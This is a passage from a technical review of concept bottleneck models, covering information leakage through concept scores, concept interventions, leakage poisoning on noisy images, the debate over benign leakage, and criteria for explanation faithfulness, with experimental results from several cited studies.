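| Species-level | Ordinary CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 | n/a |
| Per-image | Concept embedding | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 68.6 |
| Per-image | Ordinary CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 | n/a |

The vectors' extra information is more useful with per-image labels, which would explain the larger gap. When an encoder is trained on species-level labels, its displayed scores can already identify the species, so the vectors have less to add.

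A gap could also appear because the probe is a poor classifier. To check this, Saralajew and colleagues point to the probe on the vectors, which came close to the model's own accuracy or slightly exceeded it. That makes a failure of the fitting procedure unlikely. But the original head is usually a linear layer on the same vectors, so a linear probe ought to do well on them, and its success is weaker evidence that a linear probe is flexible enough for the scores. A non-linear probe might extract more from the 112 scores and shrink the gap.

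Saralajew and colleagues warn that these gaps aren't directly comparable, because the CBM's head was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards. The ordinary CBM's head receives only the concept scores, so its 3.6-point gap must have arisen without a bypass. This makes the 7.2-point gap weaker evidence of a bypass. The 15.3-point gap is much stronger evidence, since the ordinary CBM's gap with the same labels was only 1.0 points.

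The gap is a difference between two averages, so it mainly shows how much the vectors improve accuracy and doesn't show how often they led to a wrong species when the displayed scores indicated the right one.

### Exchanging encoders and heads

If a score represents "grey leg", a head from another model should be able to use it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this by training several CBMs separately on the same concepts and combining the encoder of one, g_b, with the head of another, f_a. They compared the accuracy of the combined model, f_a(g_b(x)), with that of the model the head came from. A large drop suggests that each encoder and head had learned an encoding that the other models don't share.

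On CUB, swapping encoders and heads among five joint models lowered average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Accuracy depended on the encoder rather than on whether the head had been trained with it. One encoder scored between 66% and 68% with every head, while the other four scored between 70% and 72%.

The result is good evidence against private codes in these models, but the encoders could still share a mistake because they all learned from the same photographs and species-level labels. If all five predicted leg colour from the bird's head, their scores would still be interchangeable.

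The results were very different when concept supervision was weak. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez made simple images, each containing one shape, and labelled them with ten concepts for the shape's form, colour, size and position. The models sorted the images into five classes based on shape and colour. The table shows how joint models performed as λ, the weight of the concept penalty, decreased.

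| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with exchanged head | Concept accuracy | Head's accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At the lowest λ, the models still classified almost every image correctly, but their concept predictions were only about 50% accurate. Always predicting "no" would have been 60% accurate, because each image contains exactly four of the ten concepts. The scores still carried the information the model's own head needed, but in a form other heads couldn't use. Results varied widely between pairs, which the researchers attribute to codes sometimes matching by chance.

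This is the reverse of the sparrow example, since these models get the answers right but the concepts wrong. Checking the concepts would immediately reveal the problem, which task accuracy alone would miss.

To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one encoder with five heads at once. Linear heads that receive the same scores tend to learn the same weights, so they randomly hid a fifth of the scores from each head during training. A code that suits only one head then brings little benefit. At λ = 0.1, this method raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6%, and concept accuracy from 56.6% to 62.3%. Raising λ to 1 was far more effective, as even the models with a single head then reached 100% accuracy after an exchange.

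## Replacing predicted concepts with true ones

If the head uses the concepts in the way their names suggest, correcting them should make its answers more accurate. Researchers test this by supplying true concept values and measuring task accuracy again. Accuracy often rises, but it can also stay the same or fall, and some models still give wrong answers even when every concept is correct.

### Intervention curves

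When a person corrects a concept, the model replaces that concept's score with a fixed number for "yes" or "no", usually 1 or 0, and the head then recomputes the answer. In an ordinary CBM the other scores don't change, so after someone marks the wings as black, the score for brown wings may still be high. Experiments on CUB therefore often correct related concepts, such as all the wing colours, as a group.

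Most experiments replace the person with a program that takes the true values from the dataset's labels. The program corrects a growing share of the concepts and records the task accuracy at each stage, which gives an intervention curve. It may choose concepts at random or start with those the encoder is least certain about. The order changes the middle of the curve but not its end, where every concept has its true value. In an ordinary CBM, the head then receives only the true concepts, so its accuracy can't exceed A(C), the limit set by the completeness of the concept list.

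In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured such curves for eight kinds of concept-based model on six tasks. Three of their curves have clearly different shapes. The figures are task accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with concepts corrected in random order.

| Model and dataset | 0% corrected | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
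|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, CUB | 76.7 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Hybrid CBM, CelebA | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| Ordinary CBM, AWA2 with a tenth of its concepts | 76.3 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 69.6 |

A rising curve means that the head responds to the concepts in broadly the right way and that some of the encoder's mistakes were affecting the answers. The rise is a net figure, so a nine-point gain in accuracy could come from corrections that fix 11 answers in every hundred and spoil two.

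A curve may be flat because the encoder made few mistakes, because the concepts have little to do with the answer, or because the head gives them little weight. The last explanation fits the hybrid CBM, which has 200 unnamed units beside its six concept scores. Its concept predictions were far from perfect, and the six true values are informative. A probabilistic CBM, which replaces each corrected concept with a fixed vector, reached 63.0% on the same task after full correction. The hybrid model gained less than one point, so its head must have relied almost entirely on the unnamed units.

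When a curve falls, the head predicts more accurately from the encoder's scores than from the true concept values. An incomplete concept list can't fully explain the fall on AWA2, because a separate network trained on the same true values reached 76.4% accuracy, almost seven points more than the CBM's head did with them.

### A correction that makes a right answer wrong

In the earlier example, two species both have striped chests, but the encoder scores the chest 0.95 for species A, among reeds, and 0.65 for species B, on grass. Suppose the head computes a total, 10 × (score − 0.8), and predicts A if the total is positive. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). One bird of species B sits in poor light, and the encoder scores its chest only 0.45.

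| | Score | Displayed concept | Total | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.45 | not striped (wrong) | −3.5 | 3% | B (right) |
| After correction | 1 | striped (right) | 2.0 | 88% | A (wrong) |

In training, photographs of species A had high scores, so the head treats a score of 1 as strong evidence for A. The correction also erases the only sign that the bird was on grass. If someone corrected the score for every photograph, all the scores would be 1, the head would always predict A, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. No head could exceed 50% using the stripes alone, so the whole loss comes from erasing leaked information.

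Accuracy can also fall when the concepts are complete. In the earlier example of a light with two switches, every displayed concept was correct, and the linear head was right for all four combinations of switch positions. If a person confirms switch 1, the scores for that switch become exactly 0 or 1, and the head is right for only two combinations, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If the person confirms both switches, the head is right for only one, and accuracy falls to 25%.

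A linear head trained on the true positions could get three right, but this head's threshold suits only the encoder's soft scores. Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, and only independent training avoids this mismatch. Their sequential and joint heads for the bird task learned from logits.

### The 5th and 95th percentiles

Logits make corrections harder, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. To avoid this, Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no", and later researchers have done the same.

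Almudévar and colleagues argue that this has no sound basis in probability. If z is the logit and c the concept's true value, a correction should draw on p(z|c), the distribution of logits among inputs with that value. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(z|c) = p(c|z) · p(z) / p(c).

An ordinary CBM learns p(c|z), the probability of the concept given the logit, but it doesn't model p(z), the overall distribution of logits. That distribution often has two clusters, one for each value of the concept, and a single logit calculated backward from a probability can represent either cluster poorly. A logit may also depend on the background or the species, in which case the concept's value alone can't determine the right logit.

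The percentile depends on the overall spread of the logits, but not on which logits belong to inputs with the concept. Its meaning therefore changes with how common the concept is, even if the encoder gives every input with the concept a higher logit than every input without it.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Position of the 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 90% of the inputs that have the concept |
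| 10% | above half of them |
| 5% | at the bottom edge of them |
| 4% | among the inputs that lack the concept |

The same correction is an unusually strong "yes" for a common concept and a very weak one for a rare concept. If a concept is present only 4% of the time, entering "yes" gives the head a number that belongs to a "no". CUB's rarest concepts are each present in ten of the 200 species, which puts them close to the 5% row.

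Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the percentiles for a post-hoc CBM, which derives its concept scores from an already trained network. On CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 84.7% when they corrected 40% of the concepts, then fell to 74.4% when they corrected all of them. A separate network reached 91.3% with the true values, so the values themselves did not cause the drop. A likely cause is that the head had never received 143 scores that were all near the ends of their ranges.

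Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error. Their Minimal CBM doesn't need the percentiles, because a correction can use its two training targets, 3 and −3. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, corrections helped the Minimal CBM with a weak or medium information penalty more than they helped the other models tested, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AWA2, where every model had leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all of them.

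### Leakage poisoning

Corrections should be most useful when the encoder makes many mistakes, as it might on a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by training models on clean images and adding black and white specks to at most a tenth of each test image. The table gives task accuracy on AWA2 before corrections and after they corrected every concept. The short list has a tenth of the 85 concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce".

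| Model | Concept list | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | full | 87.5% → 99.5% | 16.0% → 99.5% |
| Concept embedding model | full | 91.1% → 98.9% | 20.2% → 44.8% |
| MixCEM | full | 90.0% → 100.0% | 17.8% → 100.0% |
| Ordinary CBM | short | 76.3% → 69.6% | 15.4% → 69.6% |
| Concept embedding model | short | 90.1% → 96.7% | 17.4% → 35.5% |
| MixCEM | short | 88.7% → 98.5% | 16.7% → 83.7% |

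With all 85 concepts set to their true values, the concept embedding model still misclassified 55% of the noisy images. Those values are enough to identify the animal, since a separate network identified every animal from them. The ordinary CBM also recovered almost completely. After full correction, its head receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one, so its two curves end at the same accuracy.

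In a concept embedding model, both vectors for a concept depend on the image, and a correction selects one without changing its values. In the earlier example, the head predicted species A because the second number in the "present" vector for stripes, (2, 1), was positive. Suppose noise changes that vector to (0.4, −1.2). When a person confirms that the stripes are present, the probability becomes 1, so the head receives exactly (0.4, −1.2) and predicts B.

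Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The extra information that helps on familiar images becomes misleading on unfamiliar ones and remains after the correction. They plotted the CUB vectors in two dimensions, placing similar ones close together, and found that clean and noisy photographs formed separate groups even after full correction. Such plots can distort distances, so the accuracies are stronger evidence. The random interventions used to train concept embedding models don't prevent the problem, because they select vectors computed from training images.

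The damage varied between datasets. On noisy CUB photographs, correcting the concepts raised the concept embedding model's accuracy from 9.7% to 96.1% with all 112 concepts, but only from 6.8% to 44.6% with a quarter of them. On clean images the extra information helped, especially with a short concept list. With AWA2's short list, it let the fully corrected embedding model reach 96.7%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary CBM.

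Under a proposed minimum standard called bounded intervenability, a model given the true values of some concepts should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values. The concept embedding model missed this standard by 55 points on noisy images with the full AWA2 list.

### How MixCEM limits the damage

The researchers' own model, MixCEM, divides each concept vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. For concept i, the "present" vector is

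cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x),

where c̄ᵢ⁺ is the same for every image, rᵢ⁺(x) carries the extra information from image x, and H(pᵢ) is the entropy in bits of the encoder's predicted probability. The "absent" vector has the same form. If the encoder gives a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the extra part. At 0.7 it keeps 12%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. Encoders tend to be less certain about noisy images, so the fixed part then dominates, and a correction has an effect similar to that in an ordinary CBM.

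To support this design, training randomly drops the image-dependent parts, so the head has to work without some of them. It also penalises wrong answers computed from only the true concepts and the fixed parts. After training, the researchers usually adjust the probabilities to reflect the encoder's actual error rates more closely.

Without corrections, MixCEM did no better than the concept embedding model on noisy AWA2 images. With the short list fully corrected, it reached 83.7%, compared with 76.4% for the separate network that had only the true concepts. The extra information from the noisy images was therefore still helping.

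Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make the same claim for CelebA, but the evidence there is weaker. MixCEM reached 62.5% on noisy faces after full correction, compared with 54.8% for the separate network. The probabilistic CBM reached 63.0% from the true concepts alone, so the separate network's score understates the accuracy those concepts allow. On CIFAR-10, MixCEM reached 88.9%, below the standard of 91.3%.

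The researchers also tested a version of CUB in which the background identifies the species during training. One blackbird species always appeared in front of an aircraft carrier in training but in a sauna in the test. When every concept in a short list was corrected, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate on the changed backgrounds than IntCEM, a concept embedding model with extra training for interventions. The entropy rule has a weakness, though, because a misleading background may not raise the encoder's uncertainty about a concept such as a striped chest. The model would then keep most of the misleading information.

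### Predicting the effect of corrections from leakage

Koh and colleagues suggested estimating from concept accuracy whether corrections will work. Parisini and colleagues found models for which that estimate fails. They define an intervention score as

S_int = (accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts).

A score of zero means the model's head uses the true values just as well as a head trained on them does. For the two switches, S_int is 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points. The table compares pairs of models on three artificial datasets.

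| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 and 30.1 |
| Simple shapes | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0 and 13.9 |
| Computer-generated scenes | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67.4 |

In the last pair, neither model made any measured mistakes, yet one lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received true values instead of its own scores. The models differed only in the weight of the concept penalty, λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

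Parisini and colleagues then measured how closely their leakage scores correlate with S_int in soft and logit CBMs with different levels of concept supervision. For concepts-task leakage, the linear correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight settings. It was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on photographs of skin lesions. For interconcept leakage, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. For an older measure, which involves training small networks to predict one concept from another's score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

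The leakage scores are useful warnings, but they can't replace the test. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in S_int. Some of the correlation may also come from the choice of models, since weak concept supervision can both increase leakage and make the head unsuited to true values.

S_int can also miss leakage. In the reed example, the score for "striped chest" leaks a full bit about the species, but S_int is 50 − 50 = 0 because a new head would do no better with the true values. The curve itself still shows the leak, since it falls from 100% to 50%.

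According to Parisini and colleagues, poor results under intervention always indicate leakage, although good results don't rule it out. The claim about poor results is too strong for models in which interventions set a concept's logit to a percentile of its values. Suppose a concept is present in 4% of inputs, and its logit is always 4 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. There is no leakage, but the 95th percentile of the logit is 0. Correcting "no" to "yes" would therefore leave the logit at 0, and confirming a correct "yes" would change it from 4 to 0, which could make a correct final decision wrong.

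### Why a rising curve doesn't explain the original answer

An intervention curve shows how the head responds to new concept values, which may not reveal what determined its original answer. Suppose a model has a side channel and one concept, "striped chest", which favours species A. The encoder gives the concept a score of 0.6, so the model correctly displays "yes". The head adds 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 point for A, but the side channel adds 2 points for B, so the model wrongly predicts B. When a person confirms the stripes, the score becomes 1 and the concept adds 5 points for A, which changes the prediction to A. Many such cases would produce a steeply rising curve, even though the side channel determined every original answer.

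Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models with more leakage may gain more from corrections, so leakage can make the curve look better. This fits their finding that, of a concept's two vectors, the one for its true value can become more informative. The steep curve for the concept embedding model on CUB is therefore poor evidence that its first answers came from the displayed probabilities.

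The CUB labels are also the same for every photograph of a species, so a program that supplies all of them almost gives the model the species itself. Someone working from the photograph alone couldn't label hidden features and might mislabel others, so the gain in actual use could be much smaller than the curve shows.

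## Whether leakage is a defect

Most researchers who study leakage treat it as a fault to remove, and the failed corrections on noisy images support them. But some leaky models are more accurate than non-leaky ones both before and after corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should therefore control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument has four premises:

1. Real concept lists are usually incomplete.
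2. A model limited to an incomplete list can't be accurate.
3. A model can keep leaked information apart from the scores that a person edits.
4. Leakage kept apart in this way doesn't lower the usual measures of interpretability.

If all four are true, leakage brings accuracy at no measurable cost.

### Incomplete lists and accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga cites the cost of labelling, the difficulty of foreseeing which concepts a task will need, and the fact that CBMs with automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This lower accuracy is weak evidence of incompleteness, because wrong concept scores or an unsuitable head would also lower accuracy. The robot pictures are better evidence, since even concepts taken directly from the rule left something out.

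The claim that incompleteness leads to inaccuracy is hard to dispute, because no head can close the completeness gap using only the true concepts. Researchers disagree about what to do next. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people find a loss of accuracy highly undesirable even when it makes a model more interpretable, and cites user studies in support. Parisini and colleagues argue instead that if developers can't add the missing concepts, the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with the data available.

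Developers who care only about accuracy can use an ordinary network. A leaky concept model is therefore worth using only if it offers useful explanations and corrections that an ordinary network lacks.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model's representation of concept i, Ĉ_i, has two parts: C̄_i, which an intervention changes, and R_i, which it does not. Let R be the collection of all R_i, C the true concepts, X the input and Y the answer. The subscript −i means "every concept except i".

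- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). For someone who knows the true concepts, the leaked part adds as much information about the answer as the whole input would.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i). The editable part adds as much to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose a model gives x-rays a severity score, with 1 point for swelling and 3 points for a bone spur. Each is present in half of the x-rays, independently of the other, so the scores 0, 1, 3 and 4 are equally likely and the score has an entropy of 2 bits. "Swelling" is the only concept on the model's list. Its true value supplies 1 bit, and the other bit, whether there is a bone spur, is in the image.

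If an unnamed unit beside the concept score encodes the bone spur, it supplies the missing bit, so the leakage is sufficient. The leakage is also localized, because the swelling score still adds 1 bit to the information in that unit. If the unnamed units also encoded the swelling, the editable score would add nothing. The head could then make its decision without using the score, and correcting the score might have no effect.

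### The loss under full intervention

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third penalty to joint training. It is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

L_int = average of −log P(y|c,r).

Here P(y|c,r) is the probability that the head assigns to the right answer y when it receives the true concepts c and the leaked part r. With the best possible head, the average equals

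H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data and the concept list, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C). This can't exceed I(Y;X|C), because the model computes the leaked part R from the input X. Minimising the loss therefore maximises sufficiency. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough and that a correction changes only the editable part.

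The loss doesn't enforce localization directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The true concept always appears in the same place, so it is simpler for the head to use it there than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere.

In an experiment that supports this idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on CUB with no concept penalty, but computed L_int by replacing 22 of its units with the true values of 22 concepts. After training, supplying true values to those units raised task accuracy. The units' own values also predicted the concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random photograph with a feature scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

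### The test with 22 concepts

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven of CUB's 28 groups of related concepts, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units beside its 22 concept scores. The comparison model was an independent CBM, whose head learned only from true concepts. Both had linear heads.

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the head. The last column shows how many of these, on average, were also in the top five for an independent CBM.

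| Model | Concept ROC-AUC | Task accuracy | Shared inputs among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 93.9% | 47.6% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| Hybrid CBM with L_int | 93.7% | 73.3% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | n/a | n/a | 2.01 |

The hybrid model trained with L_int was almost 26 points more accurate than the independent one, and its concept scores were about as good. It also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without L_int, a hybrid model of this size barely responded to corrections.

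Espinosa Zarlenga found similar effects on four other tasks. One used a collection of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 photographs per class. For that task, some of the models were also trained with 75% of their unnamed units switched off at random, to keep those units from memorising photographs.

Keeping leaked information separate from the concept scores seems to matter. On AWA2 with nine concepts, soft CBMs trained with L_int started more accurate than the independent model. They have no unnamed units to hold the leaked information, so correcting their concept scores overwrote it, and accuracy fell.

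The nearly equal ROC-AUC figures are much weaker evidence that the leak is harmless. ROC-AUC is measured only on the 22 displayed scores, so it would be the same whatever the 500 other units contained. It can also fail to detect a leak inside a displayed score. If striped birds score 0.95 among reeds and 0.65 on grass, and unstriped birds score 0.1, the ROC-AUC for "striped chest" is 100%, although the score also reveals a striped bird's background.

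### Where the extra 26 points come from

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be benign and don't want developers to remove every source of extra accuracy. They ask researchers to identify the source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. In the 22-concept test, the unnamed units might record real features of the birds, such as the 90 concepts left off the list, or they might record the background.

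Testing whether the unnamed units predict the omitted concepts would be inconclusive, because CUB labels concepts by species. Units that identified the species from its usual background would also predict those concepts. The species-level labels also weaken the comparison, because the independent model's encoder may rely on cues to the species too.

This objection doesn't show that the extra accuracy is spurious. Espinosa Zarlenga claims only that the leaky model does well on the measures other researchers already use, and the test supports that. But higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model relies on evidence a person would accept.

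### Corrections that do harm on the way

Even when leakage meets both conditions almost perfectly, a correction can make an answer worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Their counterexample also applies to the x-rays. Suppose the unnamed unit records only whether the bone spur and the predicted swelling have the same value (both present or both absent). The head can still compute whether the spur is present by combining the unit with the concept score.

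One x-ray shows swelling but no spur, so its true severity is 1. The encoder misses the swelling.

| | Swelling | Unnamed unit | Spur, as computed by the head | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | no (wrong) | same | no (right) | 0 |
| After correction | yes (right) | same | yes (wrong) | 4 |

The correction fixes the swelling value but makes the head wrong about the spur, so the error grows from 1 point to 3. If the encoder misjudges swelling in 1% of x-rays, correction raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. Yet localization holds exactly, and the leaked part falls short of full sufficiency by only 0.08 bits. Giving the spur more points increases the harm without limit.

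Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their effect also depends on the head. The proof confirms this and shows how badly a correction can go wrong, so leakage that meets the definition of "benign" isn't necessarily harmless.

Training with L_int doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loss covers only the case where every concept is correct, and people usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 CUB concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

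The rises in loss were small, with the largest for each model averaging 0.0054. If the loss is the usual −ln of the probability assigned to the right species, that probability fell by about half a per cent of its value. But this is an average over many photographs, so a correction could do much more harm to an individual prediction.

To prevent such rises, Verghese and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever one more true concept increases the loss. The average largest rise fell to 0.0004, and the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

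Two of their other results count against the four-premise argument. L_int raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions somewhat, from 0.141 to 0.156, so it can worsen the usual measures. Corrections also did more harm when the concept list was less complete, which makes them least reliable where the case for leakage is strongest.

### Whether similar weights mean similar use

The comparison of weights is Espinosa Zarlenga's most direct evidence that the leaky model uses concepts in the same way as the non-leaky one. The hybrid head had 522 inputs, so an overlap of 4.31 out of five is far above chance and shows that largely the same concepts matter most for each species in both heads.

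Ranking inputs by weight doesn't show how much the lower-ranked inputs matter together, since five hundred small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The size of an unnamed unit's weight is also partly arbitrary, because the unit's values have no fixed range. If its values were ten times as large and its weight a tenth as large, every prediction would stay the same, but the unit would drop down the ranking.

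A more direct test is to disable the unnamed units. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose replacing the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and measuring the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same. A score of 100% means the side channel never changes the answer.

The 22-concept test doesn't include this score, but its accuracy figures suggest an upper limit. If the hybrid model without its side channel were no more accurate than the independent CBM, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to at most 47.6%. At least 25.7% of its answers would then change, so the score could be no higher than about 74%, despite the similar weights. The limit would be higher if the hybrid's concept scores also leaked.

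Models may also use a side channel more than they need to. Debot and Marra trained models to add two handwritten digits, with each digit's identity as a concept. These concepts determine the sum, so incompleteness can't explain why models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel. When the researchers penalised differences between the answers with and without the side channel, models with flexible heads reached high accuracy without depending on it.

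On CelebA, the same penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%, for a linear model that predicted whether a person was young. Without the penalty, many of the model's ten largest weights belonged to unnamed units. With it, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and the total weight on the unnamed units fell sharply. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce leakage a great deal without losing much accuracy, even when the concepts don't fully determine the answer.

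### A treatment decision based on an undisplayed fact

In the cancer example from Parisini and colleagues, higher accuracy may not be worth the leakage. The model recommends a treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope), but these concepts can't show whether the cancer has spread. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its concept scores.

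A clinician who checks the displayed concepts can't supervise the decision, because part of its basis is hidden. Correcting the tumour grade isn't safe either, since the edit may also change the hidden information about spread. Separating the leaked information from the editable score would prevent that, but it wouldn't help the clinician supervise the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model's explanation is partial too. A model that uses only tumour grade can't explain a treatment choice that depends on the tumour's spread, and it will also recommend the wrong treatment more often. Human experts often explain their decisions only partially. If the same incomplete list of reasons is given with the decisions of a leaky and a non-leaky model, Espinosa Zarlenga sees no argument for choosing the less accurate one.

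The two explanations are incomplete in different ways, though. The non-leaky model's explanation omits facts about the patient, but it includes everything that its head used. A clinician who knows from a scan that the cancer has spread also knows that the model didn't use this fact, and can adjust the recommendation. With the leaky model, the clinician can't tell whether the recommendation already accounts for the spread, so adjusting it might count the spread twice and leaving it alone might ignore it.

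Leakage also has limited benefit in this case, because a biopsy image may contain only faint signs of spread, or none, and a model can't leak information that its input lacks. If the scan result is available, adding it as a concept would be more reliable than relying on leakage.

### Leakage on unfamiliar inputs

The 22-concept test used photographs similar to those in training, so it gives no evidence about leakage poisoning, in which leaked information misleads the head on unfamiliar inputs and remains after the concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this concern is legitimate but considers it a matter for robustness research, because all neural networks, not just concept models, can learn misleading shortcuts.

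That reply is only partly convincing. Ordinary networks do fail on noisy images, but their developers don't promise that a person can repair the answer by correcting concepts. When the concepts are complete, such corrections can repair an ordinary CBM's answer on images where they can't repair a concept embedding model's. But MixCEM's results with a short concept list suggest that leakage can still help on unfamiliar inputs if the model limits it when the encoder is uncertain.

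### What "interpretable" should mean

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that researchers often call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word, which makes the claim impossible to test. This is a fair criticism, but some critics of leakage do define it. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can trace its output "deterministically and uniquely" to meaningful concepts. A hybrid CBM does not meet this definition whenever its unnamed units affect the output.

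Debot and Marra distinguish two meanings of "interpretable". A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow how the head turns its inputs into an answer, as with a linear layer. It is representation-interpretable if all those inputs have meanings that people understand. A linear head that copies the answer from one unnamed unit is functionally interpretable but not representation-interpretable. The comparison of top-five weights concerns how the head works, while most objections to leakage concern what its inputs mean.

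Almudévar and colleagues set a stricter standard, that each representation should encode only its own concept. For the part that a person edits, this standard is close to localization, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts their information penalty among the methods that encourage benign leakage. Almudévar's group and Espinosa Zarlenga disagree about whether the model may also use other information from the input.

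Experiments can settle many of the disputes about leakage, such as how incomplete a concept list is, how often the side channel changes the answer, whether a few corrections help, and how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They can't determine whether an explanation must include everything that influenced the answer, or how much accuracy is worth giving up for one that does. Someone identifying birds for fun may be happy with the more accurate hybrid model, while a clinician who has to justify a treatment may reasonably reject it on the same evidence.

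## Whether correct concepts explain a wrong answer

Developers usually present a concept model's displayed concepts as the reason for its answer. This explanation can be accurate even when the concepts are right and the answer is wrong, because a model can reach a wrong answer from correct concepts alone. Sometimes, though, the displayed concepts weren't the real reason for the wrong answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

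Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the supposed reasons for it, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasons the model didn't use.

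They reject two ways of measuring faithfulness. One is to have people judge how good an explanation looks, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. The other is to measure it against the right answers, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as correct ones. A wrong answer is therefore not in itself evidence against an explanation.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, but would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" models, which many people consider CBMs to be, should face the same tests as any other model. They also recommend measuring faithfulness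 on a scale, even for single inputs, because any simple account of a complex model loses something.

Later researchers have tried to make the definition testable. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. If a striped chest led a model to species B, someone who knows this should better predict its answer for a bird with a plain chest. The result depends on which birds the person sees. If all the striped birds sit on grass and all the plain ones among reeds, someone given an explanation that names the stripes will predict well even if the model responds only to grass.

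Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that nobody can check an explanation until its claim is definite. "Arthritis, because of the bone spur" could mean that the diagnosis depends on the spur, or that the spur is enough for it. Suppose a model diagnoses arthritis if it detects a spur or swelling, and an x-ray shows both. The spur is enough, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it, because the swelling alone would give the same result. If the model instead requires both signs, the diagnosis depends on the spur, but the spur isn't enough. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*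 (2026) still describes validation as an open problem.

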